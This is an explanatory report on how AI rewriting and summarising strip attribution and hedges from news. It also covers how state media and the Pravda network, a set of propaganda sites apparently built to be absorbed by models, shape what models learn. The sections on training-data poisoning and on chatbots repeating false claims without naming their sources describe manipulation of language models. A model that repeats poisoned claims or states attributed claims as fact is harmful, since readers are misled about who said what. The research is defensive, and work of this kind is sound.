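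In October 2024, Hoodline's San Jose site falsely reported that the district attorney of San Mateo County, the county's chief prosecutor, had been charged with murder. His office had actually announced on X that a man it was prosecuting would have to stand trial. Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* gives a convincing explanation from a user of the social network Bluesky. The account's name was "San Mateo County District Attorney", and the post began with the defendant's name. Software that ran the two together would have produced a title followed by a name, as in "District Attorney John Smith". The model then wrote an article about a district attorney of that name. Checking the name of the actual district attorney, Stephen Wagstaffe, would have exposed the error.

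The article credited its account of the arrest to the office's official X account. The attribution did not stop the model from misreading the post, but a suspicious reader could have used it to find the post and see the mistake. The only sign of AI was a tiny "AI" icon beside the byline. Techdirt's writer, who found the story through Google News, did not notice the icon at first.

Futurism's *AI-Powered News Site Accidentally Accuses District Attorney of Murder* (2024) credited Techdirt with the discovery. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 825* lists only these two reports, which therefore partly repeat one finding. The best separate confirmation is an editor's note, reported by Futurism, in which Hoodline blamed a "typo".

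### Invented sources

AI-written articles can also do the reverse of source laundering and attribute statements to people who never made them. In 2024, a reporter at the Powell Tribune in Wyoming noticed that stories by a reporter at the competing Cody Enterprise contained odd quotes from the state's governor and a local prosecutor, and phrases that struck him as robotic. The Enterprise reporter had been using AI (Hanson, 2024, *Reporter caught using artificial intelligence to create fake stories and quotes*), and the newspaper apologised.

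The digital rights group EFF found that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts within two months. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site published another story quoting an invented executive director. EFF suspected AI but couldn't establish whether a model or a person had made up the names.

These cases are in one respect worse for readers than a missing "police said", because a name and a job title suggest that a reporter spoke to somebody. But they are easier to expose, because the organisation can say that it employs no such person. The police have little reason to complain if a newspaper prints their real statement as plain fact.

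### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required labels on some AI-written text. It applies to "deployers", which here means newspapers, companies, public bodies and anyone else who uses an AI system professionally. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, deployers that publish AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is artificial. This duty has no grace period but doesn't cover text generated before 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

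There is an exception that most newspapers will want to use. No label is necessary if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. In its guidelines of July 2026, the European Commission (2026) set out what counts:

- A reviewer must examine the substance of the text with relevant knowledge, and must at least check its facts. Correcting spelling and grammar isn't enough.
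- Editorial control requires an editor with real authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Having an editorial policy isn't enough.
- If a model makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.
- The public must be able to find out easily who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

*European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) reports that news organisations can rely on their existing editorial procedures to claim the exception. The exception's scope therefore depends largely on how strictly regulators interpret "fact-checking". If the Courier were in the EU and its reporter only compared the model's draft with the police release, she would have checked that the model copied the release correctly, but not whether the man reached for a weapon. The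 guidelines include "ensuring the trustworthiness of sources" in editorial control, but don't specify whether a police force's word is enough. MJRC's research project *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) is examining how European newsrooms interpret the rule.

Article 50(4) doesn't require anyone to name the original source. Without human review, the Courier would have to disclose that AI wrote the article, but it could still leave out that the facts came from the police. If a reporter had rewritten the same release by hand, the article would need no label. The police press office could also use the human-review exception, since one of the Commission's examples is an AI-generated public safety warning that an official approved before it went out.

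The European Commission also says that Article 50(4) does not cover a news summary that only the person who asked for it can see, because nobody has published it. A separate paragraph requires chatbot makers to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Neither paragraph requires the chatbot to say that its account of the Eastmere shooting came from the police.

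## What rewriting and summarising leave out

The sentence "Police said the man reached for a weapon" reports what the police said, and it can be true even if the man never moved his hands. Without "police said", the sentence is a quarter shorter and still grammatical, but it states as fact that he reached for a weapon. An editor or a model that has to fit the key facts into fewer words can easily cut the attribution, because doing so removes nothing that looks like a fact about the incident.

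Changing the verb can have nearly the same effect. "Police confirmed that the man reached for a weapon" still names the source, but "confirmed" also implies that the claim is true. A writer who replaces "said" with "confirmed" to avoid repetition is therefore vouching for the police account.

### Forms of attribution loss

Suppose the Herald interviews the shopkeeper who saw the Eastmere shooting and reports, "Police said the man appeared to reach for a weapon. A shopkeeper said he raised one hand." A model could make several different mistakes when condensing this.

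| Form | Summary | What the reader no longer learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped speaker | The man appeared to reach for a weapon. | That the claim came from the police |
| Vague speaker | The man is believed to have reached for a weapon. | Who believes it |
| Merged speakers | Police and a witness said the man went for a weapon. | That the shopkeeper described something else |
| Lost hedge | Police said the man reached for a weapon. | That the police said only "appeared to" |

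Dropping the speaker is attribution loss in the strict sense. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which classifies errors in summaries of conversations, calls this "viewpoint distortion", in which a summary presents what somebody said as fact. It treats swapping the speakers as a separate error. In Eastmere, a swap could be worse than an omission, because "A shopkeeper said the man appeared to reach for a weapon" would turn the police account into a bystander's testimony.

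Vague attribution is harder to notice because the wording sounds careful. When Hagar and colleagues questioned AI tools about TikTok, some answers hedged with phrases like "is seen as" without specifying who held that view. Readers can't tell whether "is believed to have" refers to one press officer or forty witnesses. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for judging summaries, and one of its questions is whether a summary has shifted a claim from specific speakers to a "broader consensus".

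Merging the speakers makes readers think that a civilian backed the police, although the shopkeeper's account arguably contradicts theirs. Dropping a hedge is unfair to the police, because the summary then attributes to them a certainty they never expressed. If a recording later shows an empty hand, they will seem to have lied when they had only said how it looked.

### How often summaries drop the speaker

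The most direct count comes from *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026). Three small models from 2025 and 2026 (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) rewrote 2,000 English-language news articles. Each article became a summary of roughly half its length and, separately, a story of about 200 words told by an assigned narrator, such as a witness, a victim or the perpetrator. Each text was then compared with the article by the two models that had not written it, which checked for six kinds of distortion. One of these, "claim laundering", is restating what "police said" as plain fact.

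On average, the judges found claim laundering in 44.9 percent of the summaries. They found that only 1.4 percent left out who committed a harmful act, as when "the army burned the village" becomes "the village burned". At these rates, a summary of the Eastmere article would nearly always say that the officer fired, but would quite often leave out that the claim about the weapon came from the police.

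The rate for stories was lower, at 34.0 percent, but this doesn't mean stories are safer, because the judges could excuse a change that followed from the narrator's point of view. They could excuse no changes in a summary. In a separate count, software that searched for phrases such as "according to" found 0.65 attributions per 100 words in the summaries and only 0.28 in the stories.

The 44.9 percent is a rough figure. It averages three judges who differed widely in strictness, and the range within one standard deviation is 20 to 69 percent. The only human check covered 50 cases on which the models had disagreed. The judges were also told to consider any claim that the article attributes to somebody, contested or not. If a ministry said that a meeting would take place on Tuesday and the summary gives the day without mentioning the ministry, that counts as a lost attribution, though few readers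 would mind. A summary that loses one attribution counts the same as one that loses ten, so the figure is not the share of attributions lost.

Hagar and colleagues tested three tools that reporters use: ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM. NotebookLM is a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies and cites them. They asked each tool the same five questions, ranging from very broad to very specific, with 10, 100 and 300 documents loaded. The full set consisted of 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. ChatGPT accepted no more than 100 documents, so it gave 10 responses and the other two gave 15 each.

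Of the 40 responses, 12 (30 percent) contained at least one hallucination, meaning a statement that the documents did not support. The rate was 40 percent each for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13 percent for NotebookLM. In their results section, Hagar and colleagues list four faulty responses out of 10 for Gemini and six out of 15 for ChatGPT, but they must have swapped the two tools, because ChatGPT was the one with 10 responses. Their other figures imply a total of 36 hallucinations, which is also correct only if the tools are swapped back, and doing so leaves the percentages unchanged.

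Two of NotebookLM's 15 responses were faulty, against ten of 25 from the other two tools. This threefold difference is uncertain because the samples are small. If all three tools were equally prone to error, NotebookLM would still do this well by chance about 7 percent of the time. The tools also differed in their underlying models and in how they handled documents, so the result can't show that citing passages caused the difference.

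Hagar and colleagues call one of these errors "attribution drift". A senator's opinion at a hearing became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers, and concerns that a news article had quoted from a source became the tool's own assertions. They found drift both in tools that retrieve passages and in tools that read whole documents at once. But they give no separate rate for it, a single annotator coded every response, all the documents concerned one dispute, and the tools date from the summer of 2025. The study is good evidence that attribution drift happens in reporting tasks, but it provides almost no evidence of how often it happens.

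### Names and numbers lost from agency copy

Journalists also cut sources when they adapt agency copy, so a model's omissions mean little without a human comparison. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (Johansen and Baumann, 2025) compares journalists with a model, using 1,700 articles by Ritzau, the Danish national news agency, that a journalist had adapted for a particular outlet. Johansen and Baumann told the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 to rewrite each article for the same outlet, then counted what was missing from the journalist's version and the model's.

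The model omitted 25.4 percent of the agency's named entities (people, organisations and places mentioned by name), while the journalists omitted 11.8 percent. The gap was much smaller for numbers, of which the model omitted 14.8 percent and the journalists 11.3 percent.

In the wider study, DeepSeek's articles were longer on average than the human ones but contained fewer names, so a lack of space doesn't explain the missing names. The instructions may explain some of the gap. The prompt asked for a "verbose, restructured, and expansive" version, while the journalists followed whatever instructions their newsrooms gave them. A journalist who pastes the agency's text and changes two words keeps every name without trying. The comparison therefore shows how names are lost under this kind of prompt, but does not establish that a model is worse than a journalist at the same task.

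Counting named entities can also overstate or understate how much attribution is lost. The software required names to match exactly, apart from capitals and spacing, so shortening "Eastmere Police Department" to "Eastmere Police" would count as a lost name. But a model could delete "police said" without affecting the count, because the phrase contains no name. It could also keep the name while dropping the attribution, as in "Eastmere Police officers faced an armed man", which presents the force's claim as fact. The 25.4 percent therefore isn't a rate of attribution loss, though it does suggest that readers of the rewrites will find it harder to work out who the original speakers were.

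### Combining two articles

Models omitted more names and numbers when they had to combine two articles into one. When GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote a single article, they omitted 24 to 30 percent of its named entities and 10 to 14 percent of its numbers. When they combined two, they omitted 34 to 38 percent of the named entities and 21 to 28 percent of the numbers. Part of the increase occurs because two articles contain more names than one article of normal length can hold.

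The combined articles kept 78 to 83 percent of the names that appeared in both sources, but only 42 to 47 percent of those that appeared in one. Suppose a model combines the Courier's reprint of the agency story with the Herald's longer version. Both contain the police account, because both papers took it from the agency, but only the Herald includes the shopkeeper. If the pattern holds, the model will probably keep the account the papers share and may well drop the only part a reporter gathered separately.

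Some of this is reasonable, because names that appear in both articles tend to matter more to the story. A summary of a court case, for example, should mention the defendant before the usher. But a detail can also appear in both articles because they took it from the same news agency report.

Johansen and Baumann checked whether a political side could disappear in the same way. In 238 cases, one source article named politicians from only one of Denmark's two political blocs, and the other named politicians from only the opposing bloc. The combined article named politicians from both blocs in 83 percent of these cases. When a single article named politicians from both blocs, the rewrite also did so 93 percent of the time. The test looked only at names, so it couldn't show whether the politicians' positions were kept.

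### Why rewritten copy resembles independent reporting

These comparisons are part of a larger simulation. Johansen and Baumann took 104,761 articles that Danish outlets published online in 2022 and sorted them into 9,267 topics, each covering one event on one day. They then replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of the articles on each topic. For each replacement in the simpler version, a model rewrote another outlet's article on the same topic in the style of the outlet whose article was removed.

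The researchers measured how similar the articles were using cosine similarity, as the Dutch research on agency copy did, but they compared embeddings instead of word weights. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Before any replacement, articles on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.838. The average fell to 0.809 after DeepSeek rewrote half of them, so the coverage looked more varied. It rose to 0.856 when the researchers instead replaced the same articles with word-for-word copies.

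An outlet adds no reporting when it copies another outlet's story or has a model rewrite it. But rewriting makes the coverage look more diverse, whereas copying makes it look more uniform.

GPT-4o's rewrites had a similarity score of 0.914 with the articles they came from, but only 0.731 with the other human-written articles on the topic. The human-written articles scored 0.769 with one another. Many of them were lightly edited versions of the same Ritzau story, so a thoroughly reworded version stood out even though it had the same origin.

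When Johansen and Baumann removed all articles that relied on Ritzau, the remaining coverage was more varied from the start (similarity 0.762), and rewriting individual articles made it more alike. Rewriting therefore appears to add variety only when the coverage starts as near-identical agency copy, as it does in Eastmere. The gain is also modest. Rewriting half of the articles lowered similarity by 0.029, compared with 0.076 for removing the agency-based articles.

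Reporters who cover an event separately differ in wording, order and emphasis, and readers take those differences as a sign of separate work. If the Courier, the Herald and the Echo had each run the agency's article through a model, their articles about the man and the weapon would have differed in the same ways. They would also have contained fewer of the names that might lead a careful reader back to the common source.

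Johansen and Baumann compared nine combinations of model and prompt, and found that those that made coverage more varied generally omitted more names. The rank correlation between the change in similarity and the share of names omitted was between −0.83 and −0.88, where −1 would mean that a larger drop in similarity always came with a larger share of names omitted.

Results varied a good deal by prompt. Asking for only minor edits left the variety of coverage almost unchanged and reduced the loss of information. Asking the model to preserve all named sources, figures and factual claims had much the same effect, lowering similarity by just 0.007. Asking for a neutral summary of about 200 words, of the kind an agency might send out, lost the most information and lowered similarity by 0.046. The 0.046 figure is doubtful, because two other embedding models found much less extra variety in the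 short summaries, or none. Still, an editor who asks a model to make a story "our own" will probably get more omissions than one who asks for a light edit.

No newsroom took part in the simulation. The software picked the articles to rewrite at random, whereas real outlets choose their sources and may prefer the agency's version or the most prominent competitor's. The results show how these instructions change real articles, but not how often Danish newsrooms give such instructions.

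### Lost hedges in current models

Research on hedges has mostly used scientific and medical text, where authors choose words such as "may" and "suggests" with care. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 397 single-sentence scientific findings and asked them either to paraphrase each one or to rewrite it as if for the New York Times. GPT-5.4 mini then saw each pair in both orders and judged which version sounded more certain. On 240 pairs that people also rated, its judgments agreed with the human consensus more closely than a typical rater's did.

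Five small or older models changed the level of certainty in 37.5 to 64 percent of paraphrases and in 44 to 75 percent of news rewrites. Larger models did not solve the problem. For news rewriting, the results were:

| Model | Certainty changed | Certainty raised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% |

Models differ in whether they make claims more or less certain. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised certainty far more often than it lowered it, while GPT-5.4 lowered it about twice as often as it raised it. Most of the small models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, so a general tendency to overstate is plausible, though not all models share it.

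By the same measure, journalists' own news versions of these findings changed the certainty in 23.9 percent of cases. The comparison is loose because the journalists had different aims and more context, but it makes it unlikely that the models were merely reproducing how science journalists write. When Belem and colleagues read the outputs, they noticed that small Claude and Gemini models often opened with phrases such as "Scientists have" and used verbs like "discovered". Such a sentence names only a vague source, and its verb, like "confirmed", presents the finding as true.

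Summaries may drop conversational hedges more often than formal ones. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost conversational expressions of doubt, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. If English news summaries follow the same pattern, they are more likely to drop the doubt from a bystander's "I think he sort of raised his hand" than to drop a press officer's "allegedly".

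### Claims that grow broader

A summary can also widen the scope of a claim while keeping its tone. In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 described dulaglutide in its summary as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives this example and compares 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals.

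The researchers counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without a number or quantifier, moved from the past tense to the present, or recommended an action. Depending on the prompt, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. For 100 medical articles, the researchers also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for a medical journal's digest service. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

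The test is strict, since even changing "was frequent" to "is common" counts as an error, and all ten models date from March 2025 or earlier. Still, the error closely resembles attribution loss. "In this trial" limits a claim to the people and weeks studied, much as "police said" attributes a claim to a speaker. A summary that drops either phrase reads more smoothly and seems to mean the same thing.

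### Instructions and repeated rewriting

Telling a model to be accurate may not help. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Belem and colleagues had more success with newer models and more specific instructions. When they told their five models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty, the share of news rewrites with changed certainty fell from 64.3 to 41.9 percent. The instruction about certainty mainly brought the rates of overstatement and understatement closer together.

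The two teams also disagree about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee saw far fewer generalised conclusions at temperature zero and recommended it. Belem and colleagues found that temperature zero made changes in certainty more common. The teams measured different errors in different models, so both may be right, but a newsroom shouldn't count on a low temperature to preserve its hedges.

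Repeated paraphrasing can increase the distortion. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase sentences from radiology reports, it raised the certainty in 20 percent of them. After it paraphrased its own output four more times, the figure was 40 percent. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. A statement about the Eastmere shooting could pass through a model at the press office, at the Courier's desk and again in the chatbot, and each later model would receive only the previous one's wording.

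## How government-written text enters training data without its label

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Every month its software downloads the pages at a roughly random sample of addresses from a large database. A monthly release holds about 2 billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a report by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's research lab on influence operations.

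Other groups turn the archive into training datasets. CulturaX, which covers 167 languages, combines several earlier collections drawn from Common Crawl, with the merged text cleaned and duplicates deleted. Developers who use such a dataset may filter it again.

The record of who published a page can be lost when training data is prepared and used. The web address is stored separately from the text, and models are ordinarily trained only on the text, although some researchers have trained models to learn which document a fact came from. Waight and colleagues found that one of the collections in CulturaX has no web addresses and that another has faulty ones. They also point out that deleting duplicates can remove the original page and keep only another site's copy.

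A complete set of addresses wouldn't help much in Eastmere, because the addresses would lead to the three papers and not to the police. China has the same problem on a national scale. The Communist Party's Publicity Department writes scripts that party and commercial newspapers publish on government orders.

### Scripted news in an open dataset

Waight and colleagues made China the main case in their six studies because they could trace part of what the state writes. They used two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. The first is 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had linked to government scripts. The second is 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and carries officially approved content.

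In the first study, researchers searched for this material in the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX. They used the cosine similarity measure from the Dutch research on agency copy, but compared runs of five words instead of single words. The agency's sentence about the Eastmere shooting contains eight such runs and the Courier's contains six, and two runs appear in both. If every run counts equally, the score is 2/√(8 × 6), or about 0.29.

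The researchers counted any score of at least 0.2 as a match, so the Courier's sentence would qualify. The Dutch threshold was 0.65, but unrelated texts share far fewer five-word runs than single words. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 86 percent of them and the other in 95 percent.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the search term. The share among documents that mentioned soccer or the weather was close to the overall rate.

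Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, compared with 8 percent of all Chinese documents in the dataset. The ten domains with the most matches included the websites of the State Council, a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, as well as a site for reading fiction. A developer who removed every known government and news site would have left nearly nine in ten of the matching documents. The true share from government and news sites is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers' list of them was incomplete.

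Most of the 3.1 million documents share only some passages with the official text, often because one web page combines several unrelated items. Waight and colleagues think official language more often spreads through standard phrases used across the Chinese internet than through reprinted articles. A company notice that borrows a party slogan matches the official text without repeating any particular claim from it.

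The researchers also compared the matches with Chinese Wikipedia, but their headline figure is misleading. They found about 41 times as many matching documents as documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but they identified Wikipedia's documents by web address and the state's by wording. When they matched Wikipedia's articles by wording too, the ratio fell to about 12, which is a fairer figure and still large.

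### Phrases that commercial models had memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the details of their training data secret, so in the second study, researchers looked for traces of state media in the models' output. A model can sometimes complete a phrase almost word for word if the phrase occurred often in its training data. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. They counted a phrase as memorised if changing less than 40 percent of the characters would turn the model's continuation into the real one.

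Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a share at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. The ordinary phrases included a lot of website boilerplate. In one published example, a model perfectly completed a notice that other sites must keep the source of any article they download.

The researchers deliberately chose repeated, distinctive phrases, so these rates don't mean that a model had memorised up to a tenth of Chinese state media. A model could have learned a slogan from a company website without any scripted article in its training data. To address this, the team tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripts that many newspapers had printed, and reported that their finding held.

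DFRLab found that Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, had memorised a press release from CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster's English-language channel. The release advertised a documentary about the Iraq War, and the model reproduced it almost verbatim when DFRLab gave it the opening. The model did the same with an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

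### Adding scripted news to a model's training

Memorised phrases don't show that state media changes a model's answers. The third study tested this directly, by changing what a model learned from. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model with very little Chinese in its original training data, and continued its training on one of three collections:

- scripted newspaper articles
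- other articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and from similar dates
- random Chinese web pages, excluding any that matched state-coordinated media

Each version then received the same English-language training in following instructions. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version trained without the extra Chinese text.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to Chinese-language questions almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The other two collections also made its answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 random web pages both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China, without qualification, as a democratic country.

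The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial model. The scripted articles came after nearly all the other training text, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. Commercial developers also mix such articles with far more text of other kinds. The researchers got a similar result with Llama 3.1, but they acknowledge that they don't know how closely either test resembles commercial training.

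Extra training on scripted articles also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in different languages

In the fourth study, researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell the original language, then had the assistants pick the answer more favourable to China. The assistants picked the originally Chinese answer 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 percent, about what guessing would produce.

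A second version of the test covered four models and used a language model as the judge. The larger model from each company showed the bigger gap. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 88.2 percent of cases for Claude Opus and 68.8 percent for the smaller Claude Sonnet.

The fifth study found the same pattern with real people's questions from the WildChat collection of ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In half of the political requests in the WildChat sample, users asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document. They can circulate that text directly under their names. In another 30 percent, users asked for information or opinions.

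The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language. Much of what a model learns in that language about the country's politics probably comes from the national media. The lower a country ranked for press freedom, the more favourable answers about its government or institutions tended to be in its own language, compared with English. Countries with a free press showed little difference, or a slight one in the other direction.

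All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so Waight and colleagues repeated the main tests on 2026 models. All of the newer models still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable where the press was less free, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The newer models also completed state-media phrases much more often than the older ones. But larger models generally memorise more of everything, so this doesn't necessarily mean that developers now use more state media.

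Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, found a similar gap in accuracy when they tested 11 AI tools with ten false claims that favoured China. The tools repeated the claims in 33 percent of answers to typical users in Mandarin and 24 percent in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the sources available in each language. Those sources can include live search results, so the gap may not come from training.

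### How far the evidence supports a causal claim

| Study | Kind of evidence | Another possible explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Open dataset | Comparison of texts | Shared official phrases, not copied articles |
| 2. Memorised phrases | Indirect test of secret training data | The phrases came from other pages |
| 3. Extra training | Experiment on training data | The scripted text had unusual influence because it came last |
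| 4 and 5. Chinese and English questions | Experiment on the language of the question | Chinese text in general is more favourable to China |
| 6. Audit of 37 countries | Correlation | Countries without a free press differ in other ways too |

Waight and colleagues accept that each study on its own has other, possibly more innocent explanations. They argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than any alternative. The alternatives differ from study to study. The researchers also used their explanation to predict the language gap before testing it, and they preregistered their plan for the human test.

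The general tone of Chinese text is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because the third study partly supports it. Random web pages also made the model more favourable to China, even after the researchers removed pages that matched state-coordinated media, so some of the gap between languages would probably exist without scripted news. But scripted articles had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news on similar subjects, so general tone can't be the whole explanation.

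Censorship complicates the comparison because it removes criticism from ordinary Chinese pages too, so the general tone of Chinese text may be partly a result of state control. That would support the broad claim that control of the media influences models, but it isn't source laundering, in which a particular statement loses its attribution.

The community a model is intended for may not predict how it handles disinformation. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four models built from the same base model, with extra training for different language communities. When questioned in Russian, the model intended for Ukrainians resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one intended for Russians rejected it most strongly. The mix of training text and the form of the question mattered more than the intended community.

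Together, the six studies make a good case that state media influences commercial models, but they don't establish by how much. They measured how favourable the answers were but not whether the answers named the government as the source, and a favourable answer can still attribute its claims to the Chinese government.

States are also well placed to influence models this way. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. State outlets also usually let people read their articles for free, while many independent newspapers charge readers or are trying to block AI companies. A smaller study of vaccination schedules suggested that public health agencies can influence models in the same way, though that influence may be harmless.

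The Eastmere police meet few of these conditions. One release in English won't change a model's typical answers about the police in general. But if those three reprints are the only text about the shooting in the training data, they could still determine its answers about that event.

### Sites built for models to absorb

The Publicity Department's scripts were written for newspapers, and Waight and colleagues believe the scripts' influence on models has so far been unintended. The Pravda network, however, appears to be meant to influence models. Its websites pose as news outlets for particular countries and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that the network has nearly 300 active sites and published 6.3 million articles in 2025.

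DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network is meant to influence language models. The pro-Kremlin propagandist John Mark Dougan told a Moscow roundtable in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI" (quoted in Sadeghi, 2025, *AI and Data Voids*).

Common Crawl, an archive that supplies training data, held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab predicts that these pages will almost certainly skew future models. It couldn't test the prediction because the only suitable open model it had, Llama 3.1 405B Base, was trained on data ending in December 2023, before most of the pages existed.

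Results for older operations suggest more caution. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, failed for a simpler reason. Its pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive stored empty pages. (The network's sites also host paid press releases that load normally, and some of those did get through.)

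Most evidence that such sites work concerns chatbots that search the web. NewsGuard's Sadeghi reports that when the ratings company tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on false claims from the Pravda network, the chatbots repeated the claims a third of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report a much lower rate. They put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5 percent supported the false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim.

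Nearly all the Pravda citations came in response to narrow questions about details that the mainstream press hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, topics with little reliable information, rather than successful manipulation of the models. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for not publishing all of them. However, their own study is small, and both explanations can be true. An operation that publishes millions of articles can exploit a void without changing any model's training.

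Tests from 2026 also suggest that the type of question matters a great deal. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested models on topics chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of those answers and Mistral in 48 percent, which is about a fifth of all Claude's answers and a third of all Mistral's.

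One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry. Mistral answered the question eight times, sometimes finding no evidence of a capture, sometimes attributing the claim to the ministry, and sometimes stating it as fact.

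Chatbots did better on a broader set of questions. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR used 30 questions about false narratives from Russia, China and Iran and judged that the chatbots did "surprisingly well", though some summaries above search results called for more caution. Marchl and colleagues found that the free version of Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 3 of 20 answers to typical users, with citations to RT and Pravda sites, but 20 answers are too few for a reliable rate.

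Few of these tests measured how often readers learn who is behind a source. A study by the think tank Demos came closest, as reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). Demos tested five models on claims from a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. In 30.9 percent of answers, the model discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions. Another 16.6 percent treated the group's claims as legitimate or endorsed them, and 52 percent rejected or debunked them. Some of the models were old, and OpenAI said it had since retired its model from the study.

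### Why blocking the sites is not enough

According to DFRLab, a developer can block a known propaganda site from a chatbot's search results at any time, but removing its text from a finished model requires expensive retraining. Some developers therefore filter out such text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) removed the Pravda network and EU-sanctioned outlets from its training data and filtered Russian-language text by topic.

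Filters that rely on web addresses miss copies of the same text on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia contributors who used Pravda sites as sources, so a model could learn the claims from Wikipedia. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, those sites appeared in 1 of 34 answers instead of 30. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13 of 34).

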